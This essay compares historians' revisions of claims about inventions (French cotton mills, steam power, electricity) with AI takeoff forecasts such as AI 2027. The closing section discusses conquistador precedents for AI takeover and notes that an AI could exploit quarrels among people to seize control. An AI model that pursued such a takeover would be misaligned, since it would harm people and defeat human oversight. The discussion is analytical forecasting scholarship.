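Cotton spinning required a bigger change than electricity did, because spinners had worked at home. British inventors developed three spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s, and French firms later copied them. The machines usually ran on water power, and owners wanted to supervise the workers, so spinning moved into mills. Owners had to work out how to lay out the floors, carry power to every storey, keep vibration from shaking the walls apart, light the rooms without setting fire to cotton dust, and pay workers whose pace depended on everyone else's. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, used French government surveys of 340 mills in 1806 and 528 around 1840 to study how owners learned to do this.

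In 1806 a mill that ranked above 90% of the others produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one that ranked above only 10%. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Productivity grew about 3.9% a year at the bottom of the range and 1.0% at the top, so most of the improvement came from very bad mills disappearing. Few of those mills improved. Only about 5% of all the 1806 mills survived until 1840, and better ones replaced the rest.

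Metalworking and papermaking served as comparisons. Both industries adopted new techniques in these decades, but they had worked in dedicated buildings for centuries and could fit new equipment into them. Productivity rose at all levels, from the worst plants to the best. About 38% of metalworks and 12% of paper mills survived from one survey to the next, though the surveys of paper mills were more than ten years further apart.

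Floor plans survive for 59 of the French cotton mills. Those built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged from long and narrow to square. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were roughly half as wide as they were long. Fewer storeys reduced the danger from fire, and the new shape suited the layout of the machines. The plans probably come mainly from large, well-known mills, so early designs may have varied even more.

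In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58% more productive than older ones, and the gap remained after allowing for newer machinery. This suggests that owners were not simply learning to run the machines, since the oldest mills should then have done best. Owners of young mills could copy a better design, while older mills were stuck with their buildings. By 1840 young mills no longer had an advantage. Mills close to a highly productive mill also did much better than others in the same district in 1806, but by 1840 being close mattered far less.

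The two surveys are not perfectly comparable. The first recorded how much yarn each mill made, so Juhász and colleagues had to estimate sales from a list of prices, while the second recorded sales directly. War and a blockade also affected French regions differently. When the team compared mills only within the same region, productivity grew almost twice as fast at the bottom as at the top, compared with nearly four times as fast without that restriction.

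Spinning machines had large effects long before British mill design became standard in about 1830. By one estimate, the first version of the spinning jenny tripled output per worker. The price of the finest yarn in Britain fell from 1,091 to 76 pence a pound between 1785 and 1800, allowing for inflation. A poor layout reduced a mill's gains and often ruined its owner, but it did not hold back the whole industry. The difference from electricity is probably how much each machine saved by itself. A spinning machine replaced most of the labour in making yarn, while a motor that only replaced a steam engine saved less than 1% of costs, so almost all its benefit depended on reorganising the factory.

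### Hand labour and machine labour

In 1899 the US Commissioner of Labor published a study of how long it took to make the same goods by hand and by machine. It broke the work into separate operations, so economists can see which ones used power. In *Mechanization Takes Command* (2020), Atack, Margo and Rhode found that the machine method took 85% less time, which made workers about 6.7 times as productive.

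Steam or water power drove about half of the operations but explained between a quarter and a third of that gain, according to the published version of *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode 2022). If those are shares of the gain in logarithms, power made work 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, and everything else together made it 3.5 to 4.2 times as fast. Some of the rest likely came from larger factories and a finer division of labor, which Atack, Margo and Fred Bateman had earlier found to be the main reasons steam-powered factories were more productive.

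The figures separate the gain from power and the gain from dividing the work too neatly. A shop owner might divide a job into twenty small operations only because a machine could then do some of them. Part of the gain from dividing the work would then depend on power too, and an estimate of a quarter to a third for power's share would be too low. But half of the operations did not use mechanical power, so crediting steam with the whole 85% would clearly be wrong.

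### The people who could build the machines

Factories also needed people who could make and repair this equipment. According to one historian of the early cotton industry, only a few British millwrights could build the gearing for the new mills. French mill owners hired English engineers despite British laws meant to stop the engineers from leaving. In Toulouse, some of these engineers finished one mill and then built others nearby.

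Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda tested the importance of such skills in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023) by comparing the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Counties that began with low wages and many skilled mechanical workers industrialised most. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal predicted little. This fits poorly with the theory, associated with the economic historian Robert Allen, that British inventors and firms turned to machines because labour was expensive and coal was cheap. It does not refute the theory for Britain as a whole, because high British wages could have encouraged invention even if firms then built their mills where labour cost less. England also has only about forty counties, too few to separate many overlapping causes.

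### How to test a claim about complements

The idea of complementary inputs can explain too much. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) lists new plant, skills, forms of organisation, kinds of legal property, regulations, and "habits of mind and patterns of taste" among the things a new general-purpose technology needs. Putting them in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". With a list that long, a historian can always find something that changed shortly before productivity rose, or something still missing if it has not risen. Historians and forecasters can therefore make the argument fit any delay. David and Wright similarly worry that other writers had named so many general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to lasers, that history may not have been long enough for all of them.

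The claim can be tested for a specific pair of inputs, such as a machine and a new factory layout. Two inputs are complements if having one increases the gain from adding the other. To check this, a researcher needs four groups of factories: those with neither input, only the machine, only the new layout, and both.

extra gain from the combination = (both − layout only) − (machine only − neither)

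Suppose output per worker is 100 in factories with neither the machine nor the new layout, 101 with only the machine, 102 with only the new layout and 111 with both. The machine adds 1 in the old layout and 9 in the new one, so using both adds 8 more than the sum of their separate gains. If factories with only the new layout had produced 110, the machine would have added 1 in either layout, and the two would not be complements.

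Damron's mills roughly fill three of the four groups, assuming the all-electric mills had changed their layout and the partly electric ones had not. The missing group is mills that reorganised but kept steam or water power. Devine's account suggests that few could have done this, because the shafts determined where the machines stood. But David and Wright note that some of the new methods of moving materials through factories did not require electricity. Records of steam-powered factories that adopted these methods would show how much of the 10% gain a mill could have achieved without electric motors.

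A researcher should also choose the complement before looking at the results and measure it independently of them. Kelly and colleagues' argument depends on the craftsmen having been there before the factories, since a county full of factories would attract mechanics. The French study tested a prediction that could have failed. If the problem was learning to organise a mill, industries that already knew how to organise their buildings should not have had as many very unproductive plants, and they did not. The prediction about night shifts that Damron tested did fail, which removed one item from the list of things that electricity was supposed to have made possible. Nobody has yet proposed a comparable test for patterns of taste.

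## Why the revisions recur: historians on their own methods

White gave the stirrup, Ashton the steam engine and Rostow the railway credit that was challenged within about thirty years, and each invention lost much of it. The challengers used largely different evidence, with some counting graves and others comparing freight rates, but the pattern may still have a general cause. Historians and philosophers of technology have proposed several.

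When Heilbroner asked whether machines make history, he meant only whether they decide a society's economic order, and he set aside their effects on war, politics and attitudes. He admitted that he knew of no empirical studies to work from. His "soft determinism" treated technology as a "mediating factor" that shapes society and is shaped by it. He also limited the problem to market societies since about 1700, so evidence about Charles Martel can't count for or against his claim. In those societies, firms have adopted whatever is profitable and nobody has decided for society as a whole, so technical change seems to arrive from outside. He expected this to last until the public gained far more control over technology.

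Max Weber had already answered Marx's line about the two mills, in a passage that Edgerton (2002) quotes in *De la innovación al uso*. Weber thought the steam-mill could fit into a state socialist economy and that the hand-mill had existed under every kind of economic structure. Heilbroner accepts the first point in his correction about the Soviet Union. He based a forecast on what remained of Marx's claim, the part about skills and supervision. In 1967 he wrote that the computer might bring the capitalist or the commissar, but would certainly bring "the technician and the bureaucrat". That forecast has held up better than his remark that market forces were waning, which governments in Britain and the United States contradicted within fifteen years.

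### Three meanings of determinism

In *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that people arguing about determinism were often arguing about different claims. The claim about norms is that if people come to judge everything by efficiency and output, they will accept whatever machine scores best, and technology will seem to control them. The claim about unintended consequences is that inventions have effects nobody planned or could control. The strictest claim, which Bimber called nomological, is that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology fix what comes next, and societies must adapt whatever their people want.

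Bimber thought only the strict claim should be called technological determinism. Where technology shapes a society because of its norms, the norms are the cause, and the society could change them. Unintended consequences are unforeseen but not necessarily inevitable, and laws and wars have them too. By the strict standard, Marx was not a technological determinist, because he thought economic relations between people drove the development of machines.

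This matters for judging the revisions because most of the historians' evidence bears only on the strict claim. Korea had movable type without a Reformation, which refutes the idea that type compels one. It does not refute the claim that printers in Mainz set off changes they had not intended, which is closer to what Eisenstein believed. Much of a thesis can therefore survive the refutation of its strict version.

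### Broad histories and close studies

In *How Machines Make History, and How Historians (and Others) Help Them to Do So* (1988), the historian of technology Thomas Misa reviewed about ten years of writing and found that philosophers of technology were the most enthusiastic determinists. Among historians, those who explained the modern company by its technology were the most determinist, and those who studied workers on the shop floor were the least. Accounts of whole societies over long periods tended to be determinist, while close studies of firms and workshops did not.

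Two well-known books show the difference. Alfred Chandler's *The Visible Hand* (1977) covers American business from the 1840s to the 1920s. Chandler argued that the railway, the telegraph and high-volume machinry moved goods faster than markets could coordinate, so salaried managers took over the coordination. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) follows one technology, automatic machine tools, after the Second World War. Engineers had two ways to automate a lathe. In one, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the movements. In the other, called numerical control, a programmer in an office wrote the tape from a drawing. Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from machinists. The choice was less open for some aircraft parts than for ordinary work, because a machinist could hardly have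 cut their curves by hand.

The two authors could reach different conclusions without either making a mistake, because they compared different things. All the French cotton mills in the 1806 survey spun by machine, so having machines cannot explain why some were much more productive than others. A historian who studies only those mills will therefore write about floor plans and management. A historian who compares spinning in 1760 with spinning in 1840 will write about machines, because they changed most visibly over that period.

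The argument from scale predicts revision because broad studies usually come before close ones. Somebody has to suggest that stirrups changed Europe before anyone has a reason to count stirrups in graves. The first account covers a long period, so it has to treat law, skills, buildings and customs as constant. Close studies then examine these one at a time and find that some of them were changing too. If the first account gave the invention nearly all the credit, later studies can hardly give it more.

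Brey (2003) reached a similar view from philosophy. He found that scholars of technology mostly study small or middle-sized cases, while theorists of modern society work on the largest scale, and that the two are hard to link. Two decades after his own review, Misa returned to the problem in *Findings follow framings*. He asked what historians can claim to know if methods at different scales give contradictory results, and proposed combining the scales in one inquiry, including the middle scale of industries and institutions. The French mill study comes close to this, since it uses floor plans of single buildings to explain the growth of an industry.

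A close study does not automatically refute a broad one, however. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, point out that case studies are tied to their settings and hard to generalise. Thousands of free choices can also add up to an outcome that an observer could have predicted. American factory owners each had local reasons for installing electric motors early, late or never, and a historian studying any one of them would find a real decision. Yet within thirty years motors were driving most of the country's factory machinery.

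Scale does not account for every revision either. Fogel and Crafts studied whole national economies and still reduced the claims made for railways and steam. Unlike earlier writers, they specified the alternative and estimated its cost. Edgerton asks historians in general to do the same. He notes that nobody would argue that bureaucracy depends on the stapler, because everyone knows other ways to hold papers together. Other inventions look indispensable because their alternatives have been forgotten.

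### Dating technologies by their use

David Edgerton, a British historian, argued in *From innovation to use* (1999) that most historians of technology confuse technology with innovation. They write about the years when something was new, then draw conclusions about its effect on society, which depends on how many people used it. Steam appears in the histories around 1800, but it mattered more in 1900, even in Britain. British coal consumption peaked in the 1950s.

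Edgerton shows in *Creole technologies and global histories* (2007) that the use of horses for transport in Britain peaked in the early twentieth century, because railways brought more goods into towns and horses carried them from the station. In 1924 the country's largest railway company owned about 10,000 horses, as many as it had locomotives, and just over a thousand motor vehicles. Farm horses in the United States rose from 11 million in 1880 to more than 21 million in 1915, then fell back to 11 million by the mid-1930s. The German army had 1.2 million horses at the beginning of 1945. A history of transport dated by invention would have shown steam replacing horses a century earlier.

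Historians who date a technology's effects from its invention place the cause too early and link it with whatever large change was happening then. Later researchers count the machines in use and find too few to explain that change. Much of the revision of steam's role followed this pattern. Crafts's estimates reduced steam's effect before 1830 but left a substantial one after 1850, so they partly moved the effect to a later date.

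Edgerton turned the same criticism on the critics of determinism. He argues that determinism was originally the idea that the technology a society uses shapes that society, but its opponents usually define it as the idea that innovation causes social change. Their version is easy to refute because few innovations come into wide use. Many of their close studies also stop early. A well-known book by the sociologist Wiebe Bijker follows the bicycle to 1890, Bakelite plastic to 1920 and the fluorescent tube to 1945. Designers and buyers have the most freedom in those early years, before factories, repair shops and habits have formed around one design. A study that ends there will find more choice than one that continues for another fifty years, so some of the difference Misa attributed to scale may be due to the period studied.

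Edgerton accepts that use is still an imperfect measure of importance, because an invention can be used everywhere and be only slightly better than the next option. Dating a technology's importance by its use is also ambiguous. He expects a technology to affect growth most while it is spreading fastest, which may be decades before its use peaks, as it was with electricity in American factories.

### Competition as a selecting force

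Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, defended a limited determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He thought scholars had turned "determinism" into an insult and stopped considering the better arguments for it. Like Misa, he held that social choice and determinism can each be right at a different scale, but he also offered a mechanism to connect them, which he called military-economic adaptationism.

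Dafoe describes a process like natural selection. Societies and firms differ in what they adopt, for the local reasons that close studies uncover. Some of these choices make an army stronger or a product cheaper. Those who decline them lose wars, territory or customers, or see the danger and change course. Over a long enough period, the surviving societies come to resemble one another in the technologies that bring power or wealth, even if most of their people wanted something else. The argument therefore covers war, which Heilbroner had set aside, and it does not depend on invention having an inner logic.

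The selection argument applies only where a technology gives a competitive advantage and rivals can exploit it. That fits Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin's account of the Ottoman Empire, which adopted guns quickly and Arabic-script printing slowly. Competition explains much less about the contraceptive pill.

Some later work supports the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad found that over about two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several rivals than when a few dominated. Governments' policies to speed adoption followed worries about foreign competition. This is evidence that competition changes the pace of adoption, but it does not show that the result would have been the same in every country.

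Japan and China are the harder test, because Western powers threatened both. Britain defeated China in 1842, and American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Japan's new Meiji government, which took power in 1868, rebuilt the state and the army within a generation. China's Qing dynasty did not, and lost a war to Japan in 1895. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, start from the standard theory that threatened states build up their strength, and argue that it cannot explain the contrast without accounting for what the ruling elite believed. A defender of Dafoe can reply that China suffered for the delay and eventually reformed. That is true, but the same reply would work for a delay of any length, so the theory needs a time limit before evidence can count against it.

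Dafoe later found with Jeffrey Ding, in *Engines of power* (2023), that electricity took many decades to spread through the branches of the armed forces, although it affected everything from communications to weapon controls. Even under strong military pressure, how fully a military benefited depended on the skilled people, industry and infrastructure in the civilian economy.

### Rewards for revision and the choice of targets

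A sceptic could explain the whole pattern by academic incentives rather than by scale, dates or competition. Scholars make their names by overturning famous claims, and a claim often becomes famous because it is exaggerated. Historians may also have a stake in the answer. Several contributors to Smith's collection on determinism treat technologies as social products, and that view appeals to anyone who wants voters to have a say over technology.

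Re-examining famous claims can produce downward revisions even when no historian is biased. Suppose that twenty inventions each truly supplied 10% of the growth of their period, and that honest first estimates range from 2% to 18%. The invention with the 18% estimate gets into the textbooks. A second, equally careful team will get about 10% on average, and readers will see another single-invention explanation reduced. The 2% estimate would probably rise if anyone checked it, but few people have heard of that claim, so nobody writes a book to correct it.

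In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, Edgerton criticizes his fellow scholars of science and technology for "arguing against clichés" that no academic would defend. But some people do believe the clichés. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) finds that military historians can slip into determinist explanations without saying so. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) describes a public debate in which politicians and engineers speak of AI as an outside force, while specialists say technology is socially shaped. The philosopher Langdon Winner had noted that divide about 25 years earlier. If specialists' corrections seldom reach anyone else, specialists will keep finding new claims to correct.

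The record contradicts the simplest version of the sceptic's argument, that scholars gain only by debunking. When Richard John surveyed the responses to Chandler's book twenty years after it appeared, he found champions who extended its argument as well as critics and sceptics. Some revisions also raised earlier estimates. Dittmar found large effects of printing on cities after other economists had found almost none, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's figure for railways is many times Fogel's. But a wish to surprise would explain these revisions too, because by then the small estimates were the accepted view.

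Better evidence would come from claims that were not chosen for their fame. A researcher could pick fifty claims about the effects of inventions at random from an old survey, such as *A History of Technology* from the 1950s, and have several teams re-examine them by methods fixed in advance. If the revisions recur because of a problem with broad accounts, most of the claims should be weakened or qualified, including the obscure ones. If they recur because of which claims historians choose to re-examine, the famous claims should be weakened, while the obscure ones should be strengthened about as often as they are weakened.

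A second test would keep the invention, the place and the records the same and change only the scale, estimating the effect mill by mill, then for districts, then for the country. Career rewards could not explain a difference among these estimates, because they would all come from one study. The place has to stay the same because places differ in more than scale. The heavy plough was given a larger share in Denmark than in Europe as a whole, but the two also differ in soil and in the quality of their records, so scale may not explain the gap.

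Nobody has run either test. In the meantime, a reader can ask whether a researcher who disliked a revision's result would still have to accept it. That researcher would have to accept the coin evidence for the date of the Aphrodisias stirrup, and the dates of state laws on abortion and the pill. Crafts's small figure for steam before 1830 is also fairly hard to reject, because Bottomley's higher count of engines hardly changes it. But an economist can reject Hornbeck and Rotemberg's largest figure for railways, because changing their assumption about population gives a much smaller figure from the same data.

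## AI takeoff stories read as historical explanations

Forecasters have been writing about AI takeoff for sixty years. In their earliest explanations, they named a very broad cause and took for granted the conditions it depended on. In most later ones, they named narrower causes and argued about the conditions, as historians did when they asked what a mill needed besides a steam engine.

### From Good to Christiano

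The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its basic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought people would probably build the first such machine before 2000. The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so Good needed no historical precedent. But someone still has to build what the machine designs, and building was the hard part for Watt and Boulton.

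The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was surer that superhuman intelligence would arrive than of what would cause it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes a 1983 article in which Vinge wrote that the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". A historian who treated the causes of the Reformation this way would not have explained it. By 1993, in a paper for NASA, Vinge gave three mechanisms: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition among people with too much to gain to hold back. He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth.

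In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI able to rewrite its own code might quickly outgrow the rest of the world. His precedents included human evolution, in which a brain three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's eventually led to moon rockets, and the first nuclear reactor, in which a tiny change in conditions turned a dying reaction into a growing one. Hanson's precedents were the beginnings of farming and of industry. Each had greatly sped up the growth of the world economy and had spread through trade among many people, with no small group taking everything. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of precedents, since Yudkowsky chose cases in which one system changes while its surroundings stay the same, and Hanson chose cases in which a whole economy changes.

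The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both kinds of argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described an AI that improves itself and asked whether the leading project could get far enough ahead to control the world. To judge how long such a lead might last, he looked at past races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite. For the date of human-level AI, he relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reflected the assumptions of earlier enthusiasts, since about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys.

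Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued for a slower takeoff in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, and that the mediocre one will already change the economy. He therefore expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, compared with 1.7% a year for British output during the classic Industrial Revolution.

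The current texts in this argument date from 2025. In April the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave the reasoning behind its fastest part, and the group published a new model, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), in December. In October the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, published *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay on why they think such automation is bound to happen.

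| Text | Capability named as the cause | Inputs assumed to follow | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 (history) | A machine better than people at every intellectual task | The means to build each new design | None |
| Vinge, 1993 (history) | Any intelligence greater than human | Faster hardware, and rivals who won't hold back | The rise of human life |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 (history) | One AI that rewrites its own code | Hardware it has or can easily get | Human evolution, the first nuclear reactor |
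| Hanson, 2008 (history) | Machines that can do most human work | Improvements traded among many firms | The beginnings of farming and industry |
| Bostrom, 2014 (history) | AI that improves itself | Hardware and data within one project's reach | Farming and industry, the race for the atomic bomb |
| Christiano, 2018 (history) | AI that gets gradually better at useful work | Investment that grows with each improvement | Inventions that had a worse version first |
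| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | An AI that outdoes the best human coders | Judgement about research, and later money and factories | Recent AI progress, wartime bomber production |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coding, then automated choice of experiments | Growing compute, though it may run short | Trends in AI test results |
| Barnett and colleagues, October 2025 | AI that fully replaces workers | Investment and adoption, forced by competition | Simultaneous inventions, Aztec and Spanish society, the printing press |

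### The sequence in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff into four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding work of the best human engineer, but faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human researcher, and a superintelligence is far better than the best person at every mental task.

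For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long people would take to cross it without help from AI, then how much faster research would go with the AI available at that stage.

| Milestone | Median date | Years people alone would need to reach the next | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 | 25 times |
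| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

On these figures, more than a century of human research takes about a year. The last step alone, 95 years of work, takes about two months, because research by then is 250 to 2,000 times as fast. The dates are much less certain than they look. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030.

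Kokotajlo and Lifland stated their counterfactual more clearly than most historians do. They compared an AI company with the same company, using the same compute, whose researchers may not use AI. But Fogel could look up freight rates when he imagined a country without railways, while Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly had to guess. They thought a superhuman coder would write code about a hundred times as fast but speed up research only five times, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. For the superhuman AI researcher, they first multiplied together all the benefits they could think of and got 417, which they considered too high. Two other estimates came out at 26 and 24, so they chose 25. Those two estimates rested on informal polls, including one of six AI safety researchers, one of eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind,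 and an earlier survey of five people from leading AI companies.

The forecast assumes no growth in the compute used for training. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, but a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity, so a one-year takeoff would be over before much new hardware arrived. Dean (2025) projected the growth of computing power separately in *Compute Forecast*. Because the takeoff forecast holds hardware fixed, its result depends on how far better software can make up for the lack of new hardware.

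### The bet against Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman applied this rule to the AI 2027 forecast. For research to run 2,000 times as fast, AI could leave at most 0.05% of the original work at its old speed, or about one minute in a forty-hour week. Newman pointed out that, besides running experiments, people making a better model also collect and clean data, design tests and manage training runs, and some of this may be hard to automate.

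The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestones already allow for this, because a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at all the work that would otherwise slow down the rest. Newman accepted the point in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew part of the objection, but added that milestones this demanding may take longer to reach.

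Eisenstein's "printing press" raised a similar problem, because it included type, ink and print shops in many towns. If a cause is defined to include everything it needs to produce its effect, it is almost automatically sufficient, and the remaining question is whether and when it will exist. Newman and the forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will manage messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and about how much more AI could get from the same compute.

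Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, answered the question about compute in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast while compute stayed the same, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast. Sceptics object that researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Alexander accepted that this would slow progress but thought that smarter and faster researchers would find many small ways to get more from each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland give examples such as finding bugs before a run starts and stopping a failing run early.

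The estimate that half of progress came from algorithms is weak support for this, because the compute researchers had for testing ideas was also growing quickly in those years. The record therefore does not show what they would have found with a fixed amount. Economists had the same trouble separating the effects of the heavy plough and the horse harness, which spread at about the same time. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI takes nearly the opposite view from Alexander, arguing that better algorithms and data matter mainly because they let companies use more compute.

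### The December 2025 revision

The AI Futures Project's new model accounts for the compute that experiments need and for growth in compute. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from correcting the old model's estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model had a bug and left out the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting experiments added another, and updated settings added the remaining year. The group said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

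Its account of takeoff changed too. The new model gives most weight to "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, if only taste improved once AI did all the research, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates without more compute. Lifland put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence at 30% in under a year and 60% in under three years. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of automated coding, and expected little evidence within a year that would settle the matter.

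Historians' first estimates have often shrunk in the same way, once somebody examined a condition that the first account had held constant. Unusually, the forecasters examined such a condition and lowered their own estimate within eight months. Lifland reviewed the original scenario in August 2026 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). By then the group had a newer project, *AI 2040*.

### Bomber factories and conquistadors

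A superintelligence in a data centre changes little until it affects the world outside. Alexander's precedent for this step is Willow Run, the factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. Alexander credits almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Another company had already designed the bomber. Willow Run therefore shows how fast a rich country can expand an industry it knows, but it is weaker evidence about industries that would have to start from nothing. Alexander doubted the scenario's suggestion that superintelligence could do in one year what Ford did in three.

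Five years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2020) used a different kind of precedent in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He cited three conquests to dispute the claim that no single group could take over the world unless it had more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than two hundred men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean. The Europeans' technological lead was modest, so Kokotajlo thought an AI with a modest lead might also be able to take over.

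Historians have changed their view of who carried out the Spanish conquest. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stressed the indigenous peoples who fought beside the Spaniards. The most important in Mexico were the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés's allies greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. Restall thought that disease, divisions among indigenous peoples, and steel weapons explained most of the outcome, and that the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of them had been missing.

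The evidence on disease is strong for Mexico. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out, and killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, along with a large part of the population. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a US history textbook, gives the epidemic as much weight as weapons and strategy. In Peru, an epidemic, possibly smallpox, probably killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac in the 1520s. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, which was ending as Pizarro arrived.

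Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail and was still unsure how the conquistadors succeeded, and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. After readers brought up disease, he accepted that it may have contributed, and he limited the lesson to times of chaos and disruption. He also replied, correctly, that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso took ports without conquering the countries behind them, his ships carried heavy guns, and a local commander, Timoji, helped him at Goa.

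Kokotajlo claimed only that such a takeover is possible, so the many expeditions that failed do not refute him. The allies are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's argument, because with them the party that took Tenochtitlan wasn't small. Cortés joined a war between other people and ended up in charge of the winning side. An AI might do that too, but then a forecaster should look for quarrels among people that an AI could exploit, as well as for a lead in ability.

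### Is the future already written?

Barnett and colleagues draw a different lesson from Cortés. They point out that when he arrived, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over ten thousand years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, money, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. They also list inventions that two people made independently at almost the same time, such as the jet engine and the modern process for smelting aluminium. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, and that AI able to replace workers entirely is one of those technologies.

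White made a similar argument from water mills and cannon, and it has the same limit here, since it concerns where inventions come from and not what they do to a society. Similarities are also easy to pick. Barnett and colleagues name the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented, but Mesoamerican craftsmen only put wheels on small clay figures, and nobody there used carts. The Aztecs also built street grids, but when the Spaniards conquered them in 1521, the differences between the two societies mattered more than the similarities.

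Their second group of precedents is attempts to stop a technology. They write that Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the press but failed to curtail Protestantism, and that Britain banned the export of machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad. The machinery example is sound, and French mill owners also hired English engineers despite British law. The press example is half right, because Protestantism spread widely, but Spain stayed Catholic, and so did Italy despite its many presses.

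Barnett and colleagues limit the claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, which makes it close to Dafoe's argument about competition. They accept that nobody has cloned a human being, and say this is because the benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. That is reasonable, but without a time limit the same reply could explain away people's refusal of any technology so far. Kulveit objected to the essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that societies might become better at acting together, and Drago objected in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Another determinist replied in *Water Above the Ocean* that even if full automation is coming, citizens may not live well under governments that no longer need their labour.

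### Theories of history on both sides

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists, argue that the dispute over transformative AI is largely about how history works. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it likely. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead, while weak ones are willing to predict but disagree about the rate of growth or the right model. Fisher and Severini think every position depends on answers to three questions, none of which can be settled by scientific proof: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technical progress tends to accelerate, hold steady or stall.

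People were extending growth curves into the future long before AI. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have extended curves too. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks that most growth levels off in an S shape, fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now around 92%.

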